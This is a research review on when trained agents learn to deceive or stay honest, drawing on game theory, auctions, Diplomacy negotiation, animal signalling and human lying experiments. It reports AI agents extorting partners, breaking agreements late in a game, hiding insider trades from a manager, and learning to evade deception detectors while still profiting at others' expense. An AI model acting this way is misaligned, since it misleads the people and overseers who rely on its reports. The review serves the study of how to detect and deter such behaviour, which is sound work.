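Agents that anticipate how a partner will learn can also exploit that partner. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) found that LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few learning steps ahead. When they looked many steps ahead, they extorted unfair terms from an ordinary learner, and two such agents tried to extort each other. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language-model agents can also steer a partner's learning, either to exploit the partner or to reach outcomes that benefit both.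 *Coordinating Fully-Cooperative Agents Using Hierarchical Learning Anticipation* (2023) proves that even LOLA agents with a common reward can fail to coordinate if the penalty for a mismatch exceeds 1/(4η).

These results concern payoffs and cooperation, not honesty, and players in the prisoner's dilemma have no private information to misreport. The cheap-talk game suggests how anticipation might affect honesty. With a bias of 0.1, an honest sender whom the receiver believes loses 0.01 per round. A sender that exaggerates loses almost nothing while the receiver still believes it, but about 0.041 per round once they settle into the two-message equilibrium. Over 1,000 rounds, exaggerating loses less than honesty only if the receiver takes more than about 760 rounds to adjust, assuming for simplicity that it adjusts all at once. A sender that looks far enough ahead would therefore be honest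 unless the receiver learned slowly.

Some training methods let agents influence each other's learning directly by giving each other reward. Chelărescu warns that this could lead an agent to adopt a policy against its own interests without detecting the manipulation. For example, a sender could reward a receiver for acting on its reports, offsetting the losses that would otherwise teach the receiver to discount them. In work by Lupu and Precup that Chelărescu reviews, the most successful arrangement deducted such gifts from the giver's own reward. A sender might still give them if it gained more reward from the receiver's trust than it gave away.

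### Uses in training language models

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three uses of self-play for language models: training attackers against defenders, training debaters against each other, and training negotiators. The list omits the developers and models involved, so it is not evidence of how any particular frontier model was trained.

Incentives to deceive differ between attack-and-defence training, negotiation and debate. An attacker gains directly from a defender's mistakes, so the training may be meant to produce successful deception. Negotiators share some interest in reaching a deal, and a developer could strengthen that interest by rewarding their joint gain. Debaters address their claims to a judge, but a debater rewarded only for winning has no stake in the judge's accuracy. Honesty helps it win only if its opponent can expose false claims and the judge recognises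 when the opponent has done so.

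## Penalties, checks and rules that make honesty pay

A penalty for lying, such as a debate judge's lower mark, has to fall often enough, and cost enough, to outweigh what lies earn. Suppose an undetected lie earns the sender G, a detected one costs it P, and the chance of detection is q. The lie then earns (1 − q)G − qP on average. If honesty earns zero, lying stops paying when

qP > (1 − q)G.

With G = 1 and P = 3, q must exceed 1/4. If the liar keeps its gain even after detection, as the fined seller does in the bargaining example, q must exceed 1/3.

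Inspectors also make mistakes. If they penalise a fraction f of honest messages, an honest sender loses an average of fP per message, and the condition becomes (q − f)P > (1 − q)G. In the example, q must then exceed 0.325 if f is 0.1, and 0.625 if f is 0.5.

A false-alarm rate near one half is quite possible. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a small Llama 3 model to pick out deceptive messages from games between people, and it flagged nearly half of all messages. Lies are rare in these games, making up 80 in 1,000 messages in the test set, so at most about one in six of the model's flags could be right.

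Their own detector estimates how much the recipient would gain if a proposal were sincere, how much it would lose if the sender broke its word, and how much the sender would gain from being believed. It combines these estimates with the wording of the message. Of the messages it flagged, 95% were lies. That implies a low f but does not determine q. A detector that flagged 20 of the 1,000 messages and was right about 19 would also be 95% precise, but it would catch only 24% of the lies, slightly too few to deter lying in the example.

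### Penalties that a learner rarely meets

The condition concerns averages, but a policy-gradient learner responds only to penalties that occur during its training. A 30% chance of losing 3 and a 1% chance of losing 119 both make a lie worth −0.2 on average. At the 30% rate, the chance that ten lies in a row go undetected is below 3%. At the 1% rate, there is a 61% chance that 50 lies in a row go undetected, and each undetected lie makes lying more common. When a penalty does occur, it is about 40 times as large, so the resulting update may disrupt other parts of the policy.

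In some training methods, the size of a penalty makes no difference. Under a ranking like the one Miceli-Barone and colleagues used, an undetected lie ranks above an honest attempt and a detected lie ranks below it, whether the penalty is 3 or 119. Lying therefore ranks higher on average unless the probability of detection, q, exceeds 1/2. A developer who set the penalty based on average scores could end up rewarding the lies it was meant to deter.

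### Auctions in which truth is the best bid

A rule can also remove the gain from lying, so nobody has to catch liars. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The table shows the earnings of a bidder that values the item at 60.

| Highest rival bid | Bid 50 | Bid 60 (true value) | Bid 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 55 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 65 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
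| 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bidding below an item's true value can lose a profitable purchase, and bidding above it can win an unprofitable one. Neither changes the price of an item the bidder would have won anyway, so bidding the true value is never worse than any other bid, whatever the rivals do.

The rule also pushes a gradient learner towards truthful bidding. If the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a bidder with value v who bids b earns vb − b²/2 on average. The slope is v − b, which is zero at the truthful bid. In the sealed-bid bargaining game, by contrast, the slope at the truthful ask was positive and pushed the seller away from it. But the push towards truthful bidding is weak when the bid is already close to the bidder's value. A bidder with a value of 0.6 who bids 0.5 earns 0.175 instead of 0.18.

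The broker in the bargaining example illustrated the revelation principle, that any equilibrium of any mechanism has an equivalent in which all the agents truthfully report their private information. The same is true of a first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid. With two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each does best to bid half its value if the other does the same. An auctioneer could instead ask the bidders for their values and bid half of each on their behalf. A bidder with value v that reports x against a truthful rival wins with probability x and pays x/2 if it wins, so it earns vx − x²/2 on average, which is highest when x = v.

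As with the broker, honest reporting leaves the outcome unchanged, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem still applies. Honesty may also be an agent's best choice only while the others are honest, as in the halving auction. The agents also have to trust the auctioneer, because a seller that expects a broker to use its reported cost against it in the next deal has a reason to exaggerate that cost. Hammond and colleagues add that computational limits have held back practical use of the principle, though more powerful AI agents might overcome them.

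When agents can prove what they say, a mechanism may not need to reward truthful reports. Hammond and colleagues describe the "unravelling" argument of the economists Grossman and Milgrom. Suppose three contractors need 10, 14 and 21 days for a job, and each can show the client verified records. The fastest shows its records to avoid looking average. The client then expects the other two to need 17.5 days on average, so the 14-day contractor shows its records too, and the client can infer that the silent one is slowest. The argument fails if records are easy to fake or the client doesn't know that every contractor has them. Hammond and colleagues note a suggestion that software agents could disclose more easily than people because others can inspect their code. A language model's policy lies in billions of weights, so disclosure would also require much better tools for interpreting them.

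### Whether learning bidders become truthful

Even when an auction rewards truthful bidding, agents may not learn to bid truthfully. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020) studies learners that nearly always choose bids with high average past payoffs. If each bidder's values come from a fixed distribution, these learners bid truthfully with high probability in second-price auctions after an initial period of exploration. The result extends to a related auction for several advertising positions.

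Kolumbus and Nisan showed that the runner-up in a repeated second-price auction may never converge to truthful bids, as Aggarwal (2024) reports in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*. Aggarwal proves that the problem affects deterministic truthful auctions in general, and that the outcome can depend on how fast the bidders learn relative to each other.

The likely reason is that a bidder who always loses gets no feedback. Suppose one bidder values the item at 1 and always bids 1, while the other values it at 0.6. The second bidder earns zero from any bid below 1, so nothing corrects its bid if it drifts down to 0.3. The seller then receives 0.3 instead of 0.6. When values change from round to round, each bidder sometimes has a real chance of winning, which would explain the more optimistic theorem. Aggarwal also shows that, with learning bidders, some randomised auctions guarantee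 more revenue than a second-price auction with a minimum price. This is plausible because randomness can make a habitual loser's bid affect its earnings again.

### Learned auctions

For auctions of several items, economists often don't know which truthful rule earns the seller most. RegretNet, which Dütting and colleagues introduced in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017), trains neural networks to find one. One network turns bids into an allocation of the items, and another sets the payments. Training raises revenue while holding down each bidder's regret, which is

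max over v′ of u(v, v′) − u(v, v),

where u(v, v′) is the payoff of a bidder with value v who reports v′. In a first-price auction without any halving, a bidder with a value of 0.6 facing a rival bid of 0.4 would earn nothing by telling the truth and almost 0.2 by reporting slightly more than 0.4, so its regret is about 0.2. In a second-price auction, regret is always zero.

*Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022) describes training an auction with two loops. The inner loop uses gradient descent to search for the misreport that would earn each bidder the most. The outer loop then adjusts the auction to make that misreport less profitable. If bidders can still gain by misreporting, training gives that gain, called regret, more weight relative to revenue. The auction therefore improves against an opponent that searches for profitable lies, much as a poker program improves by playing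 against itself.

In three tests where the best truthful auction was already known, a version of RegretNet came within about 1.3% of the best revenue, with average regret below 0.003. In two of them it earned slightly more than the optimum (0.557 against 0.550 in one case). An exactly truthful auction cannot do that, so the excess must come from either the small remaining regret or chance variation in the test.

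*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (2026) points out that the reported regret can be far below the true figure if the method's search for misreports misses the most profitable one. The search is also sensitive to its settings, including the number of starting points and steps. Exact verification avoids the problem. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) checked its RegretNet auctions this way and found them all strategy-proof, meaning that no bidder can gain by misreporting. But verification took between 21 and 100 minutes for one set of ten auctions, and nobody can enumerate the possible lies in an open conversation the way they can enumerate bids.

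### Broken agreements in Diplomacy

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, tested punishment in a simplified form of Diplomacy. Agents could communicate only through set protocols. One let two agents agree not to attack each other on the next turn, and another let them agree on exactly which moves each would make. The agents used neural networks trained first to imitate human players and then improved by reinforcement learning. The researchers froze these networks, and each agent looked for agreements by simulating what might follow.

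When agreements were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not. The researchers then let some agents break their agreements. The simplest kind ignored its agreements when choosing moves. A more sophisticated kind assumed that its partner would keep the agreement and looked for the best move on that assumption. Agreement-breakers won up to about three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements.

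Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Some agents refused all further dealings with anyone who had broken an agreement with them. This greatly reduced the advantage of breaking agreements and sometimes removed it. Other agents actively punished the offender for the rest of the game, choosing moves to maximise

(own chance of winning) − α × (offender's chance of winning),

with α = 1. Once these punishers were in the majority, the calculating agreement-breakers won less often than they did.

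Detection is easy in this game because everyone sees the moves. If q = 1 and the offender keeps what it has taken, breaking an agreement leaves the offender worse off when its loss from punishment exceeds its gain from betrayal. The loss and the gain both change during a game, so the researchers built an agent that kept its word until the immediate gain from betrayal was high enough and its opponents' remaining strength was low enough. They tuned the two thresholds against six punishers.

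The best version kept 99.7% to 99.8% of its agreements. It usually betrayed others late, on average around turn 82 in games of about 101 turns under the non-aggression protocol. It won just over half of the games in which it betrayed anyone. Overall, it had only 1.7% more wins than the punishers under that protocol and 1.0% more under the other.

This is strong evidence that reliable punishment can make honesty the better policy for most of a game, but it is weaker evidence about co-training, because only the two thresholds adapted and the punishers never reconsidered whether to punish. Punishing others also hurts the punisher's own results, especially when many agents break agreements. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of punishers was close to an equilibrium but not at one, and they warn that agents that kept learning might start to break agreements or stop punishing others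 for doing so.

### Reputation from one game to the next

The Diplomacy agents that punished betrayal kept no record of it after a game ended, so betraying them late in a game carried little penalty. Kramár and colleagues suggest that repeated games against the same opponents could strengthen the incentive to cooperate, and they leave reputation systems to future work.

Reputation can deter lying only if agents expect enough later games. Suppose a lie earns an agent 1 point now but loses it 0.2 points in each later game with a partner who no longer trusts it. If γ is the probability that another game follows each one, the expected number of later games is γ/(1 − γ). Lying stops being worthwhile when that number exceeds five, so γ must be above 5/6. If partners discover only half of all lies, the expected number must exceed ten.

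Partners also have to recognise the liar. If a receiver can't tell ten senders apart, each lie lowers its trust in all of them, and the liar bears only a tenth of the loss. Honesty is then the better strategy only if the expected number of games is more than 50. A software agent that can easily return under a new name may escape its reputation altogether.

Even a lasting reputation has no effect on training if the agent's reward stops at the end of each game. The update for a lie then reflects the immediate reward but not the loss of trust. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' grocery sellers were trained this way. To teach an agent to protect its reputation, a developer would have to train it on sequences of games with partners who remember, and count rewards from later games towards earlier choices. The used-car market in *Agent Bazaar* shows how ratings affected sales, but not how they would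 change a seller in training.

### Training models not to deceive

Developers can also put a penalty for deception into the reward. Abdulhai and colleagues did this in the house-viewing task. Their training signal was belief misalignment, the estimated increase in the buyer's errors. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on about 9,700 pairs of dialogues and tested it on another 2,400. The table shows the results for selected versions.

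| Version of the model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Tuned to follow instructions | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered examples | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trained for task reward only (KTO) | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Trained for both reward and low misalignment (KTO) | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Trained for low misalignment (PPO) | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The paper's headline figure, a 77.6% reduction in deception, compares the model trained with PPO, a method of training on scored outputs, with the instruction-tuned model. Compared with the original model, from which training started, the reduction is about 74%. Instructing models to be truthful worked much less reliably. It lowered the deception score of a Gemma model from 0.48 to 0.33, but a larger Llama model scored 0.75 with the instruction and 0.67 without it.

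Task reward fell by nearly a quarter, from 0.52 to 0.40, so Abdulhai and colleagues seem too generous in saying that the improvement came without a significant sacrifice in performance. But the training method, rather than honesty, probably caused much of the drop. The model trained only for task reward also ended at 0.40, and fine-tuning on filtered examples cut misalignment to 0.25 with no loss of reward.

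The buyer in this experiment was naive and did not learn, and the researchers used the same measure for training and testing. Part of the improvement could therefore be specific to the model that estimated the buyer's beliefs. Testing the trained seller on people would show how much.

Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, trained models for honesty in general and then tested them for deception in a different setting, a simulated investment firm where an AI agent receives inside information about a coming merger. They counted how often the agent traded on the information, hid this in its report, and kept hiding it when the manager asked directly. They tested seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, both alone and in teams of three with separate roles for gathering information, recommending a strategy and making the decision. Single agents deceived persistently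 in 31% of runs and teams in 62%.

The training data contained no insider trading. They taught the models to disclose harmful or deceptive instructions and to admit earlier dishonesty. Ordinary fine-tuning on these examples cut persistent deception to 16% for single agents and 30% for teams. The researchers then added a step called distillation. A smaller model that had already trained for honesty acted as a frozen teacher. The student wrote its own replies, and at every word fragment, training reduced

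Σ π(x) log(π(x) / π_T(x)),

where π(x) and π_T(x) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to fragment x as the next one. The sum is large when the student favours continuations that the teacher considers unlikely. If the student begins a denial that the honest teacher would avoid, it therefore gets a correction at that point in its own reply, whereas fine-tuning on fixed examples might never show it such a reply.

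After distillation, persistent deception fell to 6% for single agents and 15% for teams. But when a sequential team of small Llama models faced a high risk of detection, the rate was 12% after fine-tuning and 14% after distillation, a difference that could be due to chance. The models largely kept their general abilities. On three standard tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, the largest loss was 3.19 percentage points, for the smallest Llama model in mathematics.

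Fine-tuning seems to have reduced misconduct more than it reduced the willingness to hide it. Before fine-tuning, teams traded on the inside information in 68% of runs and concealed this in their reports in 62%, so they hid about 91% of improper trades. Afterwards they traded on it in 37% of runs and concealed this in 32%, so they still hid about 86%. A model with less to hide tells fewer lies, which is a benefit, but that is little reassurance about bargaining, where an agent has private information to protect even if it has done nothing wrong.

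These models did not compete with one another for reward during the honesty training. A harder test would be to train them afterwards to bargain for profit and see whether they stayed honest.

### What a detector misses

The main objection to penalising detected lies in training is that it selects for lies the detector misses. A falling detection rate may therefore mean that the agent has become more honest or only that it has become better at evading detection.

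*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) studies spoofing in a simulated stock market. Spoofing means placing orders that one plans to cancel, to give other traders a false impression of demand. The American legal definition depends on the intent to cancel, so, like Ward and colleagues' definition of deception, it is hard to apply to a program that has merely learned what is profitable. Byrd trained a detector on examples from a hand-written spoofing program, then trained a new agent for profit alone, which learned to spoof without being instructed to. Byrd then used the detector to guide training, either by multiplying the reward for a profitable sale by one minus the detector's score, or by making high-scoring actions less likely. The table gives average results, including those for traders who predict prices from the order book, the main victims of spoofing.

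| Trading agent | Detector score | Agent's profit | Order-book traders' profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest strategy | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 |
| Trained for profit | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
| Trained with reduced rewards | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |
| Trained with reweighted actions | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |

Byrd concludes that the guided agents earned high profits without learning to spoof, but defines spoofing as behaviour that gets a high detector score and acknowledges that the guidance can only inhibit what the detector recognises. Order-book traders lost about 50 times as much to the guided agents as they did alongside the honest strategy, which suggests a less favourable reading. The guided agents may have found legitimate ways to profit at those traders' expense, or something close to spoofing that the detector did not recognise.

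Reducing the reward for a suspicious profit takes away part of the gain and adds no further loss, so P is zero. At a score of 0.755, a spoofing profit of 61,764 would still have counted as roughly 15,000, almost 30 times what the honest strategy earned. Honest trading was therefore never the most rewarding option, and the penalty led training to favour any behaviour that combined a high profit with a low score.

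The reply to the objection is that evading detection can make deception less effective. Hammond and colleagues summarise an experiment by Wang and Wellman in which spoofing adapted to escape a series of improving detectors but became less effective with each adaptation. They compare this to a spammer who gets past a filter by using strange spellings that also make the message less persuasive. They add that more sophisticated strategies might evade detection without losing effectiveness.

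The penalty condition shows how much a disguise can reduce a lie's gain before the lie stops being worthwhile. With P = 3, a lie that gains 1 and gets caught half the time loses 1 on average. If disguising the lie lowers the chance of detection to 0.1, it is worthwhile as long as it still gains more than 1/3. A disguised lie that gains 0.4 would therefore survive training, but the liar would gain much less than it did from the original lie before anyone was checking, so the detector would have reduced the harm without making the agent honest.

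Evading a detector weakens a deception more when the detector and the victim respond to the same features. In a market, an order that the detector classifies as ordinary may also look ordinary to other traders, so it moves the price less. In conversation, the detector and the victim can easily respond to different features. A detector of false statements would not flag the house seller's remark about the bakery, so training against that detector could replace lies with misdirection, with little loss to the seller. A penalty based on the buyer's beliefs is harder to evade this way if the estimates of those beliefs are accurate.

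## How learned agents differ from animals and from people in markets

Many animal signals are reliable enough for other animals to act on, even though animals have no detectors, judges or auctioneers. People in markets have courts and inspectors, but in experiments they mostly tell the truth even when nobody could catch them lying. Whether we can expect similar honesty from trained agents depends on what keeps animals and people honest.

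### Why animal signals can stay honest

Tufted capuchin monkeys give a hiccup-like call when they notice a snake or a wild cat, and other monkeys look around or flee upwards. Low-ranking monkeys sometimes give the same call when a dominant monkey is guarding food and no predator is near. If the others flee, the caller can take the food. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, call these false alarms deceptive in the functional sense.

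Monkeys ignore alarm calls more often when they are competing for food. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt found little acoustic difference between real and false alarms. They also found that monkeys that were not competing reacted to recorded false alarms as often as to real ones. The monkeys seem to respond to the situation rather than the sound. They may be discounting unreliable calls, or they may just ignore every signal while competing for food.

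Ignoring every alarm is too dangerous for a listener. Suppose, for illustration, that a listener loses 1 point by fleeing and 50 by staying put when a predator is really there. Fleeing is worthwhile if more than one call in 50 is genuine, so callers can lie most of the time and listeners still do better by responding. If genuine calls are rarer than that, listeners stop responding and false alarms gain the caller nothing.

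A signal can also stay honest because faking it would burden the sender too much. The biologist Amotz Zahavi argued that a signal must be a burden to its sender to be honest, an idea known as the handicap principle. The standard example is the peacock's fan, which only a fit bird can grow. *Maynard Smith revisited* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2025) cites an experiment with blue jays in which honesty persisted when the burden of signalling was large and disappeared when it was small.

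Punishment may keep a signal honest even when the signal takes little to produce. Female paper wasps, for instance, have facial markings that take little to produce and indicate how aggressive they are. A fight reveals whether a wasp's behaviour matches its markings, and biologists have suggested that other wasps punish a mismatch. Clark and Kimbrough (2017), in *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, simulated this idea with 3,000 agents in three castes of different strength, 85% of which began by misrepresenting their strength. An agent could flee an opponent or fight it, and a winner took more from a loser that had lied. In the default settings, for example, a winner from the middle caste took half of an honest loser's resources and three quarters of a dishonest loser's.

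Severe punishment eventually eliminated deception. Somewhat milder punishment left some of it, and how much depended on the caste structure. Punishing liars was profitable in this simulation, so agents had no reason to stop doing it. The Diplomacy agents that punished broken agreements had to accept a lower chance of winning.

### The Sir Philip Sidney game

Relatives also have a reason to be honest with each other because they share genes. The biologist John Maynard Smith used the Sir Philip Sidney game to study how honesty depends on both relatedness and the fitness an animal loses by signalling.

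A donor has some water, and a beneficiary may or may not be thirsty. Only the beneficiary knows which, and it can signal for the water before the donor decides whether to give it. The donor survives for certain if it keeps the water and with probability U if it gives it away. The beneficiary survives for certain if it gets the water. Without it, a thirsty beneficiary dies, and one that is not thirsty survives with probability V. A signal reduces the beneficiary's chance of survival by a cost c. Each player tries to maximise its inclusive fitness,

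F = own payoff + r × the other's payoff,

where r is their relatedness, which is 0 for unrelated animals and 1 for clones. This has the same form as the reward of a cheap-talk sender that receives a share w of the receiver's payoff.

Suppose U = V = 0.8 and r = 0.5, the relatedness of full siblings. If the beneficiary is thirsty, the donor scores 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 by giving the water and 1 by keeping it. If the beneficiary is not thirsty, the donor scores 1.3 by giving and 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4 by keeping. The donor therefore does better knowing whether the beneficiary is thirsty, but the beneficiary does better with the water either way. Its score rises from 0.5 to 1.4 if it is thirsty and from 1.3 to 1.4 if it is not.

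If signalling doesn't reduce the beneficiary's payoff, both thirsty and non-thirsty beneficiaries ask for the water, and the donor learns nothing from the signal. If signalling reduces the payoff by 0.15, only the thirsty one asks. The loss is the same for both, but the liar has only 0.1 to gain. With these values of U and V, the loss has to exceed 0.2(1 − r) to deter lying, so a smaller loss is enough to keep closer relatives honest.

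If half of all beneficiaries are thirsty, there is a second equilibrium besides honest signalling, in which the donor gives the water every time without waiting for a signal. The donor then scores 1.30 on average, compared with 1.31 under honest signalling, while the beneficiary's average rises from 1.28 to 1.40, so the pair's combined score is higher without signalling.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi had pairs of Q-learners play the game, with inclusive fitness as their reward. The beneficiary could stay silent, signal weakly at a cost of 0.25 or signal strongly at a cost of 0.75. Each pair played 500 rounds, choosing at random for the first 50, and the researchers ran 1,000 pairs for each set of values. The table shows how often each learner settled on the strategy the researchers expected.

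| r | V | U | Donor's expected strategy | Beneficiary never signals | Donor follows expected strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Always keep | 83.3% | 97.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Always give | 46.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.95 | Always give | 82.4% | 48.2% |

In two of the three cases, the most common outcome was giving without any signal. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that the game provides no incentive for honest signalling, but their experiment could not have detected one. In every run they report, the beneficiary was either always thirsty or never thirsty, so it had nothing to tell the donor. The donor's best action was also the same in both states, because giving to a relative was never worth the sacrifice with the first set of values and always worth it with the other two.

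They also argue from the payoffs that signalling can never be worthwhile, because it lowers the beneficiary's score whatever the donor does. This comparison holds the donor's action fixed, but a signal is useful only if it changes that action. The results are better evidence that learners tend to drop a signal that lowers their score when it cannot affect the outcome, though fewer than half of the beneficiaries in the second case settled on permanent silence.

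### Selection in bacteria and robots

Bacteria reproduce fast enough for researchers to watch signalling evolve. In *Conflict of interest and signal interference*, Popat, Pollitt and colleagues (2015) studied a species whose cells release signal molecules. Cells respond to these molecules by releasing more of them and making enzymes that break down food for every cell nearby. A cell that signals or responds less saves energy and still gets some of the food.

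The researchers divided each population among ten tubes and started every tube with one, two or ten clones from the previous round. Tubes that grew well contributed more cells to the next round. After 20 rounds, or about 120 generations, bacteria from the single-clone tubes signalled more than their ancestors, while those from the ten-clone tubes signalled less and responded less to signals. Common interest therefore sustained communication, and when it was weaker the result was closer to silence than to lying.

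Theory had predicted that, at intermediate relatedness, cells would manipulate others by signalling heavily to make them produce enzymes while producing few themselves. Popat and colleagues confirmed that this strategy could be beneficial, because a mutant that made no enzymes did even better when they added synthetic signal to its culture. But the strategy never evolved. They suggest that the same internal mechanism controls both signalling and responding, which makes it hard for evolution to raise one and lower the other. A network that plays both sides in self-play also uses one mechanism for sending and receiving. But it can learn to behave differently in each role if its input identifies the role, so sharing a mechanism probably does less to prevent manipulation.

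Deceptive signals evolved among simulated robots. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues placed ten robots at a time in an arena with food and poison that looked the same from a distance. The robots could emit blue light that others could see. Only eight could feed at once, so a robot that drew others to the food risked losing its place. Small neural networks controlled the robots, and their weights started out random and changed by mutation and recombination over 500 generations.

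The researchers formed colonies of either clones or unrelated robots, and selected either the best individual robots or the best colonies. In three of the four combinations, the robots evolved useful signals and performed better than colonies with disabled lights. In the fourth, unrelated robots selected individually tended to light up far from the food, and others still approached the light in 17 of 20 populations. Colonies of this kind did worse than those with disabled lights.

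The robots probably evolved to approach the light before it became misleading. Early in evolution they flashed at random but gathered around the food, so more light came from there and approaching it was a good way to find food. Robots that flashed elsewhere could then exploit this habit. Their attraction to light weakened over the last 200 generations. Blumenkamp and Prorok's self-interested agent similarly exploited trust that its team had developed under different conditions.

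Genetically unrelated robots communicated usefully when selection acted on whole colonies, so relatedness was not essential. This reasoning also applies well to trained agents, because developers can reward a team's results even if its members have nothing else in common.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, followed unrelated, individually selected robots in more detail. The information that the robots' light gave about the food peaked at generation 16, then fell as the robots evolved to stay dark near the food, but it never reached zero. When the light carried little information, other robots barely responded to it, so a robot lost little by lighting up while feeding, and selection against doing so weakened. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never emitted light near food, but 11.2%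 emitted it there more than half the time.

As receivers come to ignore a message, policy-gradient training should similarly have less effect on how senders use it, so some honest messages and some ineffective lies could persist for a long time.

In a later experiment, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, compared five levels of relatedness between 0 and 1. They divided each robot's field of view into quarters, ranked the quarters by how much blue light came from each, and recorded how often the food lay in each rank. Their measure of reliability was

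R = 1 − H/log 4,

where H is the uncertainty about which rank contains the food. If the food is equally likely to be in any quarter, R is 0. If it is in the brightest quarter 70% of the time and in each of the others 10% of the time, R is about 0.32.

Signal reliability rose with relatedness (correlation 0.58), and robots with more reliable signals found more food. The frequency of signalling was not significantly correlated with relatedness, so counting flashes would have missed the main effect, just as counting a language model's messages reveals little about their accuracy. Among unrelated robots, those that could see the blue light did worse than those that evolved unable to see it. Receivers can in principle evolve to ignore a bad signal, but these apparently had not done so completely after 500 generations.

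### When cooperation rewards deception

When partners refuse to help cheats, cheats have a reason to hide their cheating. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) models a population in which helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b. Conditional cooperators try to help only those who help in return, but they mistakenly help known cheats in a fraction s of encounters. Open cheats never help. Deceivers never help either, but they conceal this, which lowers their payoff by d, and cooperators fail to recognise them with probability q.

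When nearly everyone is a conditional cooperator, each of them earns b − c per encounter. A deceiver receives help if its disguise works or its partner makes a mistake, so it earns

b(q + s − qs) − d.

With b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and s = 0.2, cooperators earn 1 and an open cheat earns 0.3. If d is 0.1 and the disguise works 80% of the time, a deceiver earns 1.16 and deception spreads. If the disguise works only half the time, a deceiver earns 0.8 and deception cannot spread. Concealment benefits a cheat only because cooperators discriminate. If they helped everyone, open cheats would do better than deceivers, who would still lose d to the disguise.

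Deceivers that keep spreading eventually replace the cooperators. Once they have nobody left to exploit, open cheats replace them. McNally and Jackson show that deceivers and cooperators can coexist if cooperators get better at spotting deception as it becomes more common. For example, if q equals the share of cooperators in the population, the values above lead to an even mix of the two.

McNally and Jackson also compared 24 species of primates, scoring each from 0 to 3 according to whether it forms coalitions, shares food and helps to raise the young of others. Species with higher scores had more reports of deception, even after allowing for brain structure and the amount of research on each species. But they stress that nearly all the reports were anecdotes. Observers may also find deception easier to recognise in species with more complicated social lives. The model is more persuasive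 than the comparison, and the incentive it describes applies to any learner that can gain from appearing cooperative. The Diplomacy agent that kept nearly all its agreements and then broke one late in the game benefited from looking trustworthy.

### Why people lie less than they could

People often tell the truth even when lying would earn them more money and nobody could punish them for it. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 experiments. In a typical one, participants privately roll a die and receive more money for reporting a higher number. Researchers can't tell whether a particular person lied, but they can compare a group's reports with what chance would produce.

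The data cover more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. On a scale where the highest payment is $1, an honest group would average about 50 cents, and a group that always lied for maximum profit would average $1. Participants averaged 62 cents, so they gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. They were about as honest when researchers raised the stakes as much as 500-fold or repeated the task up to 50 times.

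Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why. In one, participants drew from an urn and reported whether they had drawn the higher-paying outcome. When the chance of drawing it rose from 10% to 60%, the share of people who falsely reported it rose by almost 30 percentage points. A dislike of lying alone cannot explain this, because the lie is the same in both cases.

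People's wish to avoid being suspected of lying can explain this. Suppose that half of the people with a low-paying draw report a high-paying one. If only 10% of draws pay well, about 82% of the people who report a high-paying draw are lying. If 60% pay well, only 25% are, so a high report is much less suspicious. People also overstated less when a computer made the draw and the researchers could recover the true result. Changing what participants believed about other people's reports had no significant effect.

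Of the explanations that Abeler and colleagues tested, only two fit all the results, and both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to appear honest. In a simple version, a person who lies receives

money − C − k × P(lied | report),

where C is a fixed personal cost of lying, P(lied | report) is the probability that someone making that report is lying, and k measures how much the person cares about it. Someone who tells the truth does not pay C but may still attract suspicion. An agent trained only for profit has neither cost in its reward.

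These experiments measure what people report when acting alone and don't cover bargaining. People who would not lie about a die roll may still ask for more than they would accept, as participants did in *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism*.

In markets, a seller with a good reputation attracts more customers, so appearing honest is profitable as well as pleasant. But an audience can encourage exaggeration. *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse* gives the example of low-ranking chimpanzees, which exaggerate their distress calls when a listener outranks their attacker and might intervene.

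Customers can also leave. Suppose a customer would gain 5 from another seller and switching costs 1. A seller whose lies leave the customer with less than 4 will lose the customer once they find out. This limits how much a seller can lie, even if it doesn't care about its reputation. But in many co-training games, the training program fixes the pairs, so a receiver can refuse a deal but cannot look for a better partner.

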